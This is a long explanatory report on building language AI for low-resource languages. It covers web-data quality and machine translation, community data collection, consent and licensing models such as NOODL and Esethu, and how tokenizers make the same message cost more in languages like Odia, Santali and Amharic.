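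Larger Wikipedia editions have this problem too. Holwerda (2026), in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a report by the news site 404 Media that Wikipedia editors had restricted several paid contributors whose AI translations introduced errors.

Showing that the bad text exists is easier than establishing how much it damages later models. Katz and colleagues found that general-purpose models tend to write Yiddish that is too German and reads like a translation. Bad training text would explain that, but so would training on much more German than Yiddish.

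There is also good evidence that machine translation can help. *The AI Democratization Paradox* (Zhu and Walker, 2026) examines what happened after Wikipedia added Google Translate to its editors' article translation tool in January 2019. Google Translate produces a draft, which an editor is supposed to correct before publishing. The study followed 132 language editions from 2017 to 2020. Of these, 78 got Google Translate at once and 12 got it later. The other 42 did not get it in that period because Google did not support their languages, and they served as the comparison group.

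This is a natural experiment, since no Wikipedia community chose when it would get the program. Zhu and Walker used the comparison editions, and every edition's earlier record, to estimate how many translated articles each would have published without the program. The estimate is more credible because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and because Zhu and Walker found no effect when they pretended that the change had come six months earlier.

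By the last six months, the editions with Google Translate were publishing 119 more translated articles a month on average, a rise of 139%. Editors deleted a smaller share of translated articles than before, and each article drew as many readers. But the best-resourced tenth of editions gained three to four times as much as those in the middle, and over ten times as much as the smallest. Differences in how well Google translated each language did not explain this, and the pattern held when Zhu and Walker adjusted for edition size. The share of translations that started from English rose from 68% to 81%.

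These results fit the Greenlandic case better than they first appear to. A large edition has editors who can correct a draft, while a small one may have none. The study measured quality by deletions and by an automatic score for features such as references and sections. Neither measure shows whether the language is correct, and both work worst where editors are scarce. For example, no one will delete a bad article if none of an edition's editors speak the language. The data also end in 2020, before chatbots made it easy to produce whole articles in minutes.

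### What a careful builder does

The cheapest precaution is to pay native speakers to read a random sample before anyone trains on the text. The sample can be small. If 30 of 100 random pages are in the wrong language, the true figure is probably between 22% and 40%, which is enough to show that the collection needs work. They should also read a sample of what the filters removed, because good text that the pipeline lost won't appear in the accepted pages. Penedo and colleagues released their data from before the filtering step, which makes this possible.

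People who check whether text reads naturally need clear instructions, because their judgements can differ widely. Of two people who checked Czech documents for HPLT 3.0, one marked 34% as unnatural and the other 1%. People agree much more often about which language a text is in. In CommonLID, annotators disagreed on only 3.2% of the lines that more than one of them labelled, and most of those disagreements were between two kinds of Arabic. A builder can therefore rely on one reader to spot the wrong language, but should have at least two look for clumsy or machine-made text and discuss where they differ.

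Random samples can miss a problem that is concentrated in a few sites. Šuppa and colleagues gave an AI agent tools for searching the Slovak collection, for under $3 a run. A native speaker then labelled samples of what it found, without knowing where they came from, and the labels supported six of its seven findings. For the network of machine-generated sites, 14 of the 19 labelled pages were defective, against 2 of 25 pages chosen at random. A simpler method, in which the same model just read 300 pages that the classifier had scored with low confidence, did slightly better for less than half the price. Unlike the simpler method, the agent measured how common each problem was and wrote a rule for finding it again. The rules check all 26.5 million documents in under a second, so a builder can rerun them on every new crawl.

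Both this audit and the Yiddish one depended on records of where each page came from. A builder who keeps only the text can't search by web address or remove a bad site after discovering it. The crawl date is also worth keeping because it shows when a suspicious source appeared.

For some languages, it makes more sense to assemble a smaller collection from known sources than to use a general crawl. For Yiddish, though, Katz and colleagues gathered 915 million words from nine known sources, about three times as many as are labeled Yiddish in the web-crawled dataset mC4. About 723 million came from more than 12,000 scanned books in the Yiddish Book Center's digital library, and most of the rest came from two discussion forums.

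The model they trained on it did better in Yiddish than five open models of similar size. Only one of those five lists Yiddish as a supported language, so the result is stronger evidence for dedicated training than for clean text. The collection also leans towards literary prose from the past hundred years, and the agreements for parts of it allow only research or non-commercial use.

Few languages with so little text online have a library collection of 12,000 books. Without one, a team has to create new material with people who speak the language.

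## Collecting language data with communities: consent, pay and ownership

To make new language data, speakers record themselves, transcribers write down what they said, translators put it into another language and reviewers check the results. At each step, people other than the speakers often choose the material, pay for the work and gain the right to decide who may use it.

### Recording, transcribing and checking

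Scripted recordings take the least work to process, because the sentence a speaker reads aloud also serves as the transcript. In late 2025, a team at Maseno University in Kenya had 59 Dholuo speakers, all under 60, read whatever sentences appeared on a phone screen. The sentences covered subjects from farming to robotics. Seven reviewers worked on the recordings, which total 51 hours, according to Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* (2025).

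Organisers who use a script can also decide how people should speak. For *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) paid eight speakers of isiXhosa, a South African language, to read articles from a government magazine. When some of them read the numbers in English, the team asked them to use isiXhosa, partly to preserve words that may be falling out of use. This meant that the team, rather than the speakers, decided what counted as good isiXhosa.

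Spontaneous speech is closer to how people will talk to a service. It makes up three-quarters of *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a collection of about 3,000 hours from 4,777 speakers of five Kenyan languages. But someone has to transcribe such recordings. For *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025), a Kenyan team recorded conversations in three languages, transcribed them and translated them into Swahili. The project produced 30,000 sentences per language in a year. Many people were keen to help for the sake of their language, but the team concluded that building large datasets also requires funding.

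Checking recordings easily falls behind collecting them. In the Common Voice project, volunteers read sentences aloud and check one another's clips. Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* lists 120 hours of Dholuo from 46 speakers, of which only 30 hours had passed the check.

Contracts and local law determine who owns the finished data, and the owner is often the organiser rather than the speaker. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from CIPIT, a Kenyan centre for intellectual property law, describes a simple precaution in which contributors record on a "split sheet" at the start who is doing what and what percentage each will hold. Even then, ownership may give little control. Google promises in *Introducing WAXAL* that its partners keep ownership of the African speech they collected, but it releases the whole collection under an open licence.

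### A research network, a broadcaster and an employer

Masakhane is a network of researchers working on African languages. According to Chenai Chair in *Linguistic Diversity* (2026), it began with volunteers who had little money and were not taken seriously. Chair leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of the network and now gives grants. The network's researchers have mostly shared their data openly. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) lists three Masakhane projects whose data anyone may use if they give credit, and a fourth whose users must also share any adapted version on the same terms.

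The Masakhane African Languages Hub has attracted far more applicants than it can fund. A pilot in 2025 drew 93 applications, HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) reports. The Hub runs a later programme, LINGUA Africa, with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's charitable arm. Its call drew more than 800 applications, and the Hub chose 26, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for Lingua Africa* (2026). Projects could apply for up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits, iAfrica reports.

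Grants also bring conditions. The Hub wanted voice data in 18 languages for a call that closed in January 2026, according to ITWeb Africa's *Masakhane initiative to tackle Africa's digital language gap*. Prime Progress' *African languages study grants now open* reports that grantees had to make all their data, models and code freely available. Researchers could design their own projects, but a community could not have used the money for recordings it wanted to restrict.

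Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five iwi (tribes). In 2013 it met elders and other native speakers, who confirmed that its purpose was to pass on the Māori spoken in their region. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) traces the station's later technical work to that meeting. The station had thousands of hours of archived recordings, and 84% of the tribes' members lived outside the region. To make the archive useful to them, staff began transcribing it by hand. This was so slow that in 2018 the station got a grant to teach computers Māori.

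The station first won the elders' support and recorded them reading phrases. It then appealed to everyone else, including children and learners. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

Te Hiku Media regards itself as the guardian (*kaitiaki*) of these recordings, not their owner, and has written this into its Kaitiakitanga licences. It may use recordings from its pronunciation app to improve its own models, but only in ways that fit Māori values and help the language. People who upload recordings to its transcription tool remain the guardians of those recordings, and Te Hiku Media forbids anyone to use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Kukutai (2024) adds that the licence for the underlying software also forbids using it for surveillance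 and tracking. Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that technology companies tried to buy the rights to Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser, and it refused.

Karya, a nonprofit launched in Bengaluru, India, in 2021, treats data collection as a job. TIME reports that it sells data to technology companies at the market rate, covers its costs and passes the rest on to poor rural workers. NDTV's *Why Manu Chopra's AI Startup Karya Pays Rs 450 An Hour* describes a typical task as reading simple sentences aloud in one's mother tongue. Workers pick tasks in a phone app, and Karya checks each completed task and pays through mobile banking. The DRK Foundation, a philanthropic fund, puts the rate at $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. If Karya sells the same data again, the workers who made it receive the proceeds.

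The hourly rate is generous, but most workers earn little in total. By July 2026, Karya had paid $4.42 million in wages and signed up more than 200,000 workers, an average of at most $22 each, or less than five hours' pay. Microsoft's *Village by village, creating the building blocks for AI tools* describes one worker who earned about $25 for five hours' work spread over 11 days. (Microsoft is a major client, and Karya began as one of its projects.) This is welcome extra money, but not enough to live on. Resale payments give workers a share of the income, but not a say in who buys their recordings.

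| | Who chooses the task | Where the money goes | Who may use the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masakhane and its Hub | Researchers, within the terms of each call | Grants to projects | Usually anyone |
| Te Hiku Media | The station, for a purpose its elders confirmed | Grants to the station | Te Hiku, for the benefit of Māori |
| Karya | Karya and its clients | Hourly pay and resale proceeds to workers | Clients who buy a licence |

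### From open data to terms set by contributors

Common Voice has moved from one of these models towards another. More than a million people have given it over 30,000 hours of speech in 300 languages, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025). The foundation, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, long published these recordings under CC0, a Creative Commons legal tool that waives as many rights as the law allows. Anyone could download the recordings for a language, build a product from them and sell it without crediting or paying the speakers.

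Maseno University's *Common Voice Piloting Alternative Language Data Licenses Workshop* points out that communities with a history of exploitation may not want to give their voices to foreign companies for free. In November 2025 Mozilla launched the Mozilla Data Collective, where the owner of a dataset can choose the licence, limit who uses it and set a price. According to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025), the owner keeps the whole price and the buyer pays Mozilla 5% on top. By May 2026 more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets on it, and owners could approve or reject each request for access. The launch announcement had said that communities could sell their data, but the Mozilla Foundation (2026) still listed payments as coming "soon".

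Access to Common Voice's own recordings has changed too. Since October 2025, the Mozilla Foundation says, developers have had to open an account and accept terms of service to download them. The isiXhosa recordings in Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) still carry the CC0 label, but the same page prohibits resharing them. Since CC0 waives the copyright, the ban presumably rests on the terms that users accept, and those may not bind someone who gets a copy elsewhere.

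The new controls belong to whoever uploads a dataset, usually an organisation. A university can now refuse access to a company it distrusts. Whether the people it recorded can require it to do so depends on what they agreed with the university beforehand.

### Indigenous data rights and open licences

Many Indigenous groups want more than a price. They claim *data sovereignty*, a people's authority to decide how others collect, use and share data about them, including their language. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples supports the claim, since its Article 31 covers control over oral traditions and other cultural heritage. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network of researchers and advocates, set out four principles known as CARE:

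- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- Authority to control: they should govern that data themselves.
- Responsibility: people who work with the data should show how they are supporting the community it came from.
- Ethics: the community's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

CARE was a response to an earlier set of principles, FAIR, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet both, because FAIR allows conditions on access. Open licences are harder to reconcile with CARE. A Creative Commons licence gives everyone the same permission in advance, and the licensor can't revoke it. A community that chooses one is exercising its authority to control the data, but it gives up most of that authority by doing so, and any collective benefit then depends on what other people choose to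 build.

Okorie and Omino argue that licensing a dataset to everyone on the same terms is unfair when the users are so unequal. They tell an invented story, based on conversations with African developers, in which researchers build a dataset in 20 languages and their funder releases it under CC0. A technology giant then uses it to build a translation tool that the contributors' own schools can't afford. They compare this to a copyright case in which South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the law could not require blind readers to get permission as if they had the same access to books as everyone else.

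One could object that the contributors in the story are free to use the same data to build a cheaper tool. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, replies that a company with more money and computing power will build one first and take the market. That is plausible for a language with millions of potential customers, but less so for one with a few thousand speakers, where it is more likely that no company will build anything.

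### What NOODL and Esethu change

In response, Okorie and Omino worked with colleagues in 2024 to write the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), whose terms depend on where the user is. Users in developing countries (any the World Bank does not class as high-income) must give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must also provide a benefit that the community chooses, such as money, computing power or a role in the project, before they use the data.

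Some of the licence's terms remain unclear. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell products made from the data, but only outside those countries, and CIPIT agrees. Tarkowski, who analysed the licence for Mozilla, which supports it, finds no general limit on commercial use. He notes that Chinese companies owe no benefit, because China counts as a developing country. The licence requires users in rich countries to provide a benefit, but the notes to the Maseno team's Dholuo recordings only "encourage" them to form partnerships, so it is unclear which version applies.

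Rajab and colleagues at the South African company Lelapa AI developed the Esethu licence with partners. Under it, data is free to use for research and for commercial work by African companies, while other companies pay a fee. A company counts as African if it is registered and based in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. The fees must pay for more recordings in isiXhosa or another African language, which gives speakers more paid work.

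Rajab and colleagues project that reinvesting fees could turn their first 10 hours of isiXhosa into 893 within a year. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of what the dataset cost to make and grows by 20% each quarter. On those assumptions, the year's income would be about 16% of the original cost, enough for fewer than two more hours at the same cost per hour. Reinvesting fees is a sound principle, but a funder shouldn't plan around that forecast.

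Both licences also work only if the community holds the copyright, so it can't use them for a recording that legally belongs to a museum, a missionary society or a broadcaster. Local Contexts, which helps Indigenous communities manage their cultural heritage, began designing licences in 2008 but found that its partners' most urgent problem was material whose copyright they didn't hold, according to its *TK Licenses*.

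### Whether anyone can enforce the terms

A breach of NOODL ends the user's rights automatically, though the user can regain them by fixing the breach within 30 days. Breaches can be hard to detect, because a company can train a model in private and the finished model may show little trace of any particular recording. Tarkowski leaves open whether a community could enforce the benefit-sharing terms at all. His April 2026 analysis describes NOODL as applying to a single dataset, though the Mozilla Data Collective also lists a small set of translations from Mada, a language of Cameroon, under the licence.

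Ordinary terms of use have had some effect. Researchers had used JW300, a collection of translated Jehovah's Witnesses texts, for African languages. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) reports that OPUS, a public library of translated text, removed the collection after a legal audit confirmed that it broke the source website's terms. Such terms may have less effect on a company's private training data, because outsiders can't inspect it and no public library's reputation is at stake.

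Te Hiku's strongest protection may be that it holds the recordings and runs the software itself, so it could turn buyers away without going to court. Smaller groups may not have the money to do this. Telkom University's *Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) describes a researcher, Keegan, who decided not to release a Māori voice model publicly and is discussing guardianship with three iwi. A local company donated the hosting and computing power, but only for a year.

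### When participation is for show

Organisers can sincerely consult a community after they have already made most of the important decisions. Dholuo representatives learned about intellectual property and helped choose the NOODL licence for the Maseno team's recordings, which gave them more say than most speakers get. But Mozilla and the university had already set up the project to try out a community licence and picked the Dholuo community for it, and the speakers still read sentences from a screen.

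Who counts as the community also matters. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* summarises a discussion in which Omino distinguishes language communities, who keep a language alive, from data communities, who build datasets. A company that consults a university's language researchers has consulted the data community, but a grandmother whose stories end up in the dataset may never have heard of the project.

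Letting speakers choose the purpose affected whose speech Te Hiku recorded, what it built first and who benefited. Its elders cared about the Māori of their own region, so the station began with the speech of elderly native speakers and built a tool to transcribe it. A company developing a voice assistant would probably have started with short commands in standard Māori from as many people as possible, and not used the archive. This example doesn't prove that community control produces better technology, because Te Hiku also had a large archive and more than 20 years of local trust before that meeting.

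A practical test of whether speakers had a share in the design is what they could have done if they had objected. They had a share if they could have changed the task, moved some of the budget or stopped the release, but were only suppliers if all they could do was decline to record.

### Who can say no for a language

Some people don't want anyone to digitise their language. Chair has seen younger speakers want to collect recordings because it connects them to their families, while elders say "absolutely not" because the language feels too personal. Refusing can also protect the community. Chair thinks projects should record a refusal clearly and accept that the work won't happen. But she admits that this leaves a gap in governance when others keep pushing to digitise, and she says she doesn't know who owns a language or who can give permission.

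Each possible source of consent has drawbacks. A speaker can consent to the use of her own voice, but hardly for everyone else who speaks the language. Chair says a project may need the approval of a chief or village headman, but she also warns that patriarchal norms can keep women from taking part. A team can't learn from his approval what those women want. Chair would also include state-recognised language councils, though a minority that distrusts the state may distrust its council too.

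A family's objection to the use of a grandfather's recordings should normally be final, and so should a community's objection to the use of ceremonial speech. Letting elders stop an adult granddaughter from recording her own everyday conversation is harder to justify, because the language is hers too. A team can leave out the material that elders want to protect and still accept everyday speech from adults who choose to give it. This won't satisfy an elder who objects to any digital version of the language, and the team should say so instead of reporting that the community agreed.

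Teams need to settle consent, pay and ownership before training a model. The Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* notes that people have no realistic way to remove their data from models afterwards. Someone who changes her mind can ask for her recordings to be removed from a website, but models already trained on them will stay in use.

### The cost of restrictive terms

The strongest argument against tight control is that it may leave a language with no services. Rajab and colleagues cite a project in Oshiwambo, a language of Namibia and Angola, that produced more than 5,000 translated sentences. The team never released them because it could not find an African-centred licence that would benefit the people who had made them. Te Hiku acknowledges in its own article that withholding knowledge to protect it can also keep it from the people it belongs to, and so stop them passing it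 on.

Licences can also conflict. Van Gassen points out that nobody may publish a dataset that combines material under a share-alike Creative Commons licence with material under a non-commercial one. Esethu's research terms are non-commercial, so its isiXhosa recordings can't go into a published dataset with the share-alike data from the Masakhane project. Each new custom licence makes such conflicts more likely, and small local teams are the least able to pay a lawyer to resolve them. If Okorie and Omino's reading of NOODL is right, the licence could even stop a Kenyan start-up from selling a Dholuo app to Dholuo speakers.

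Open data doesn't guarantee a service either. The Kenyan team behind the three-language collection made its speech recordings free to everyone, then had to urge developers to build applications with them. If a language has few potential customers, that may matter more to developers than how the data is licensed.

A community that wants services but fears exploitation can allow some uses in advance and require permission for the rest. It might let anyone use its recordings for research, schools and clinics, let local businesses use them in products they sell to its speakers, and ask large companies to negotiate. It should also name someone to answer requests, because a company willing to pay may otherwise get no reply and move on to another language.

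## Why the same message costs more in some languages

The program that splits a team's training text into tokens also splits every message users send and every reply they get. Most companies charge by the token, and the same conversation can take more tokens in one language than in another. It can cost a service five times as much in Odia, a language of eastern India, as in English.

### How a tokenizer splits text

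The program, called a *tokenizer*, works from a fixed list of tokens, its vocabulary. Most developers build this list with *byte-pair encoding*. It starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a collection of text, and adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, such as 200,000 tokens.

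Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, illustrate the procedure with the phrase "she shakes shoes". Counting the spaces, it starts as 16 tokens. The pair *s* and *h* occurs three times, so it becomes the token *sh*, which leaves 13 tokens. Next, the space merges with the *sh* that follows it, which leaves 11. Then *e* and *s* merge, which leaves nine (the underscore marks a space):

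sh · e · _sh · a · k · es · _sh · o · es

After many thousands of merges, many tokens are whole words. In a mostly English collection, the most frequent pairs are English, so a fairly rare English word can get its own token while a word that every Odia speaker uses daily does not.

Text that the vocabulary doesn't cover stays in small pieces. Computers store text as bytes, and the usual encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter but three for a letter in Devanagari, Odia or Ol Chiki (the script of the Indian language Santali). A tokenizer with no merges for Ol Chiki therefore needs three tokens per letter. *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (2025) explains the splitting of Arabic, Hindi and Bengali text in the same way.

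### What the token ratio multiplies

The *token ratio* measures the result:

token ratio = tokens in the language ÷ tokens in the English equivalent

If a language needs twice as many tokens for the same content, that content costs twice as much at the same price per token. The reply also takes about twice as long to write, because a model produces one token at a time. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) added tokens to the vocabularies of existing models and found that the time saved closely followed the number of tokens saved (a correlation of 0.98).

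A higher ratio also reduces how much text fits in the model's *context window*, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) counted tokens in 120 pieces of programming advice for beginners. Bengali had a ratio of 1.56 with OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer. At that ratio, a 128,000-token window holds only as much Bengali as would take about 82,000 tokens in English, so a tutoring service would have to drop the start of a lesson sooner in Bengali than in English.

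The difference in cost between languages can be larger than the difference in token count. Many services resend the whole conversation with each new message, and some companies charge more for long inputs. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, simulated such a conversation at the prices of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which double once an input passes 200,000 tokens. French used 1.41 times as many tokens as English, and passed that limit at the 29th turn, while English passed it at the 41st. Between those two points, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

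### Measurements and costs in India

In 2023, Petrov and colleagues found token ratios as high as 15, and Ahia and colleagues showed that these ratios led to unequal prices. Tokenizers have improved since then, but unevenly. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) counted tokens in 2,009 sentences professionally translated into 25 combinations of Indian language and script. The table gives token ratios for four of these combinations. Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for the country's languages.

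| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B and 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are both old, but OpenAI kept GPT-4o's tokenizer for later models, including GPT-5. Its vocabulary is about twice the size of GPT-4's, which helped a great deal with Hindi but didn't help with Santali. Script is only part of the problem, since Mizo uses Latin letters and still needs nearly twice as many tokens as English.

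Many Indians type their languages in Latin letters. On GPT-4's tokenizer, this took roughly half to three-quarters fewer tokens than typing in native scripts. On Sarvam's, it took 9% to 37% more in 10 of the 11 Indian languages tested, so a tokenizer built for native scripts can make messages cost more for people who type in Latin letters.

To show what the ratios cost, Arimbur and colleagues imagine a customer-support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month. In English, each chat has 800 tokens of input and 400 of output. GPT-4o charges $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the monthly bill is

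(80 × $2.50) + (40 × $10) = $600

or ₹56,640 at the exchange rate of 5 November 2026. Multiplying by the token ratio gives ₹89,145 in Hindi and ₹283,601 in Odia.

These are estimates for an invented service. They assume that the bot replies in the user's language and that ratios from encyclopedia-style sentences hold for support chats. They leave out discounts for repeated text. They also leave out any fixed instructions in English, which would narrow the gap because they would cost the same whatever the user's language.

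On the same assumptions, and if Sarvam's paid service uses the same tokenizer as its publicly released model, Sarvam 105B would cost about ₹3,600 in English and ₹5,100 in Odia. The English bill is about 16 times higher on GPT-4o, a bigger difference than any token ratio in the study. An Odia bot on Sarvam 105B would cost less than a tenth as much as an English one on GPT-4o, though the prices don't measure the quality of the answers.

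A model can have a low token ratio because it uses many tokens for English, rather than few for the other language. Sarvam-1, an older model, has a ratio of only 1.07 for Marathi, but it uses 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o does. Measured against GPT-4o's English count, its Marathi ratio is 1.25.

Prices per token can mislead in the same way. Serval found that Anthropic's recent Claude models used about 84,000 tokens for a set of English news articles that six other tokenizers encoded in 52,000 to 54,000. A team comparing suppliers should calculate what each would charge for the same document.

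### Tokens per word are a different measure

Some studies compare tokens per word instead, which can give a very different result. Suppose a sentence takes 20 words and 26 tokens in English, but 12 words and 36 tokens in Zulu. English uses 1.3 tokens per word and Zulu 3.0, so the per-word ratio is 2.3. But the bill depends on the total number of tokens, and that ratio is 36 ÷ 26, or 1.4. The per-word ratio is higher because Zulu, like Chichewa, expresses more in each word.

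*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) covers 20 African languages and 11 tokenizers. Its "premium" is the per-word ratio, although the paper describes it as the extra cost of expressing the same meaning. Its cost tables list the cost of 1,000 words in every language, but 1,000 words of Zulu usually carry more meaning than 1,000 words of English. Its figures for delay and context have the same flaw.

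The error can be large in dollars. Somide estimates that a busy chat service using GPT-5 would pay $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic, 7.4 times as much. Churchill and Skiena compared whole sentences from the same collection of translations, using the same tokenizer, and found that Amharic needed 5.91 times as many tokens as English. At that ratio, the Amharic bill would be about $1.08 million.

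For some languages, the per-word ratio is too low. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) measured token ratios on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The table compares these ratios with Somide's figures for the same tokenizer.

| Language | Per-word ratio (Somide) | Token ratio (Câmara) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| Igbo | 1.42 | 1.75 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1.88 | 1.47 |
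| Zulu | 2.26 | 1.62 |

By Somide's measure, Hausa is the cheapest African language in Latin script and Zulu the most expensive. By Câmara's, Zulu costs less than Hausa.

The gaps in the table are only a rough guide because both the texts and the measures differ. Câmara's ratio for Vietnamese is 3.56, while Churchill and Skiena found 1.50 with the same tokenizer. A single legal document may not be typical, and the number of tokens in an accented letter can depend on how a file stores the accent.

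### Whether the penalty also lowers accuracy

Somide compared the per-word ratios of 15 languages with GPT-4o's average scores on three tests and found no correlation (r = 0.04). Amharic had by far the highest ratio but a middling score of 59%. Wolof had a low ratio but scored lowest, at 37%, probably because the model had seen very little Wolof in training.

Somide concludes that builders can switch to a cheaper tokenizer without worrying about quality. That doesn't follow, because switching tokenizers means switching or altering the model, and a comparison of languages within one model doesn't show how well another model would do.

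However, *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five subjects and found lower accuracy in languages with more tokens per word in all 50 comparisons. Only 12 of these results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. According to the study, languages with little training text also tend to have more tokens per word, so the lack of text may explain both the higher token counts and the lower accuracy.

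Separating the two causes requires models that differ only in their tokenizers. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) compared such models in 22 languages. Models using a tokenizer designed to make token counts more equal across languages were slightly more accurate in 14 languages and slightly less accurate in six, mostly within the margin of error. The models were small and many scores were close to what guessing would produce, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It still suggests that developers can reduce the penalty without a large loss of accuracy.

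### Building a fairer tokenizer

A larger vocabulary has room for more tokens from neglected languages. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) describes a tokenizer built from text in about 200 languages. It can merge common groups of words, such as "of the", which most tokenizers split at the space. With the same vocabulary size as GPT-4o's tokenizer, it needed fewer tokens in 161 of 204 languages, including 6% fewer for English, 72% fewer for Odia and 85% fewer for Santali. With a vocabulary of 524,288 tokens, it needed fewer than GPT-4o's tokenizer in every language except German.

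When a tokenizer's vocabulary is a fixed size, improving it for some languages makes it worse for others. A later version of the researchers' tokenizer still trailed GPT-4o's in 44 languages, so they tripled the training text for those languages. The new version overtook GPT-4o's in 33 more languages but fell behind in eight others, and it lost some of its advantage in Indian languages. Enlarging the vocabulary reduces this tradeoff but makes the model bigger, because a model stores a separate list of numbers for each token. The researchers have not yet tested a model that uses their tokenizer, so they have shown only that it splits text into fewer tokens.

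A large vocabulary alone doesn't help a script that is missing from the training text. Somide's counts of tokens per word allow a fair comparison between tokenizers, because a text has the same number of words whichever tokenizer splits it. Google's Gemma 4, with a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, needs 3.0 tokens per Amharic word, while GPT-5 needs 9.0. But for text in N'Ko, a West African script, Gemma 4 needs 10.7 tokens per word, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 needs 7.5 with a vocabulary of only 152,000.

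A language can get most of the benefit from a fairly small share of the tokenizer's training text. Serval trained tokenizers on French and English and varied only the proportions. Raising the French share from nothing to a quarter cut the token ratio from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising it to three-quarters reduced the number of tokens in French text by only another 2% and increased the number in English text by 4%. French shares an alphabet and many words with English, so a language with its own script may need a larger share.

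Foroutan and colleagues developed a parity-aware version of byte-pair encoding, which chooses each merge to help the language that currently needs the most tokens. Suppose the same sentence takes 30 tokens in English, 45 in Swahili and 90 in Odia. Ordinary byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent pair in the whole collection, which probably comes from English text. The parity-aware version merges the most frequent pair in the Odia text, and continues with Odia until another language needs more tokens. In a test with 30 languages, this cut the Gini coefficient of token counts from 0.064 to 0.007, with almost no change in the total number of tokens.

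The method protects only the worst-off language at each step. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) found that the gap between English and several Southeast Asian languages widened by 36% as the vocabulary grew from 45,000 to 135,000 tokens, because English kept benefiting from new merges. The method also works best with matching translations, which many low-resource languages lack.

*MoTo* (2026) trains a small tokenizer for each of 21 languages and combines their vocabularies. This reduced the number of tokens needed for text in all 20 non-English languages, without harming performance in English. The system has to choose a tokenizer for each text, which could be difficult when a message mixes languages.

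Some models have no fixed vocabulary and read bytes directly. This removes the bias in choosing merges, but a Hindi letter still takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. The Byte Latent Transformer, which Churchill and Skiena describe, groups bytes into longer pieces and starts a new piece where the next byte is hard to predict. If the part that makes those predictions was trained on little Odia text, it may split Odia into more pieces than English. Foroutan and colleagues noted in 2025 that no one had studied whether such models treat languages equally.

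### Changing a model that already exists

Most teams can't afford to train a model from scratch, so they need to adapt an existing one. Adding tokens to it is hard because the model has learned a list of numbers for each existing token but has none for a new one. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) resumes the tokenizer's original merging procedure on text in more languages. It keeps the old tokens' numbers and starts each new token with the average of the numbers for the pieces it replaces. The researchers used this method on an 8-billion-parameter model designed to run on users' own devices.

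Resuming the merges can work better than adding tokens from a separate tokenizer. In *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025), resuming the merges compressed Uzbek text 6% to 24% more, depending on the original tokenizer and the number of tokens added, but made almost no difference for Urdu. Even adding many tokens may help only a little. When Serval used a simple method to add 24,269 French tokens to Qwen 3's tokenizer, the token ratio fell only from 1.56 to 1.43.

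Churchill and Skiena tried to avoid retraining. They gave a small Llama model single tokens for characters it had previously read in pieces, and estimated each new token's numerical representation from those of the pieces. They then compared the model's internal states after it read a sentence the old way and the new way, on a scale where 1 means the two states point in the same direction. The best method averaged 0.81 across 12 languages but only 0.62 for Amharic. The researchers warn that this score may not reflect performance on real tasks, so a team would need to test the model's answers before using the method.

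### Changing the price

Companies could also charge by the character instead of by the token. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) recommends this because a company that charges by the token can earn more by reporting more tokens than its model produced. Charging by the character would also reduce the price gap between languages, but not close it. In Serval's news articles, French needed 31% to 58% more tokens than English, depending on the tokenizer, but only 18% more characters.

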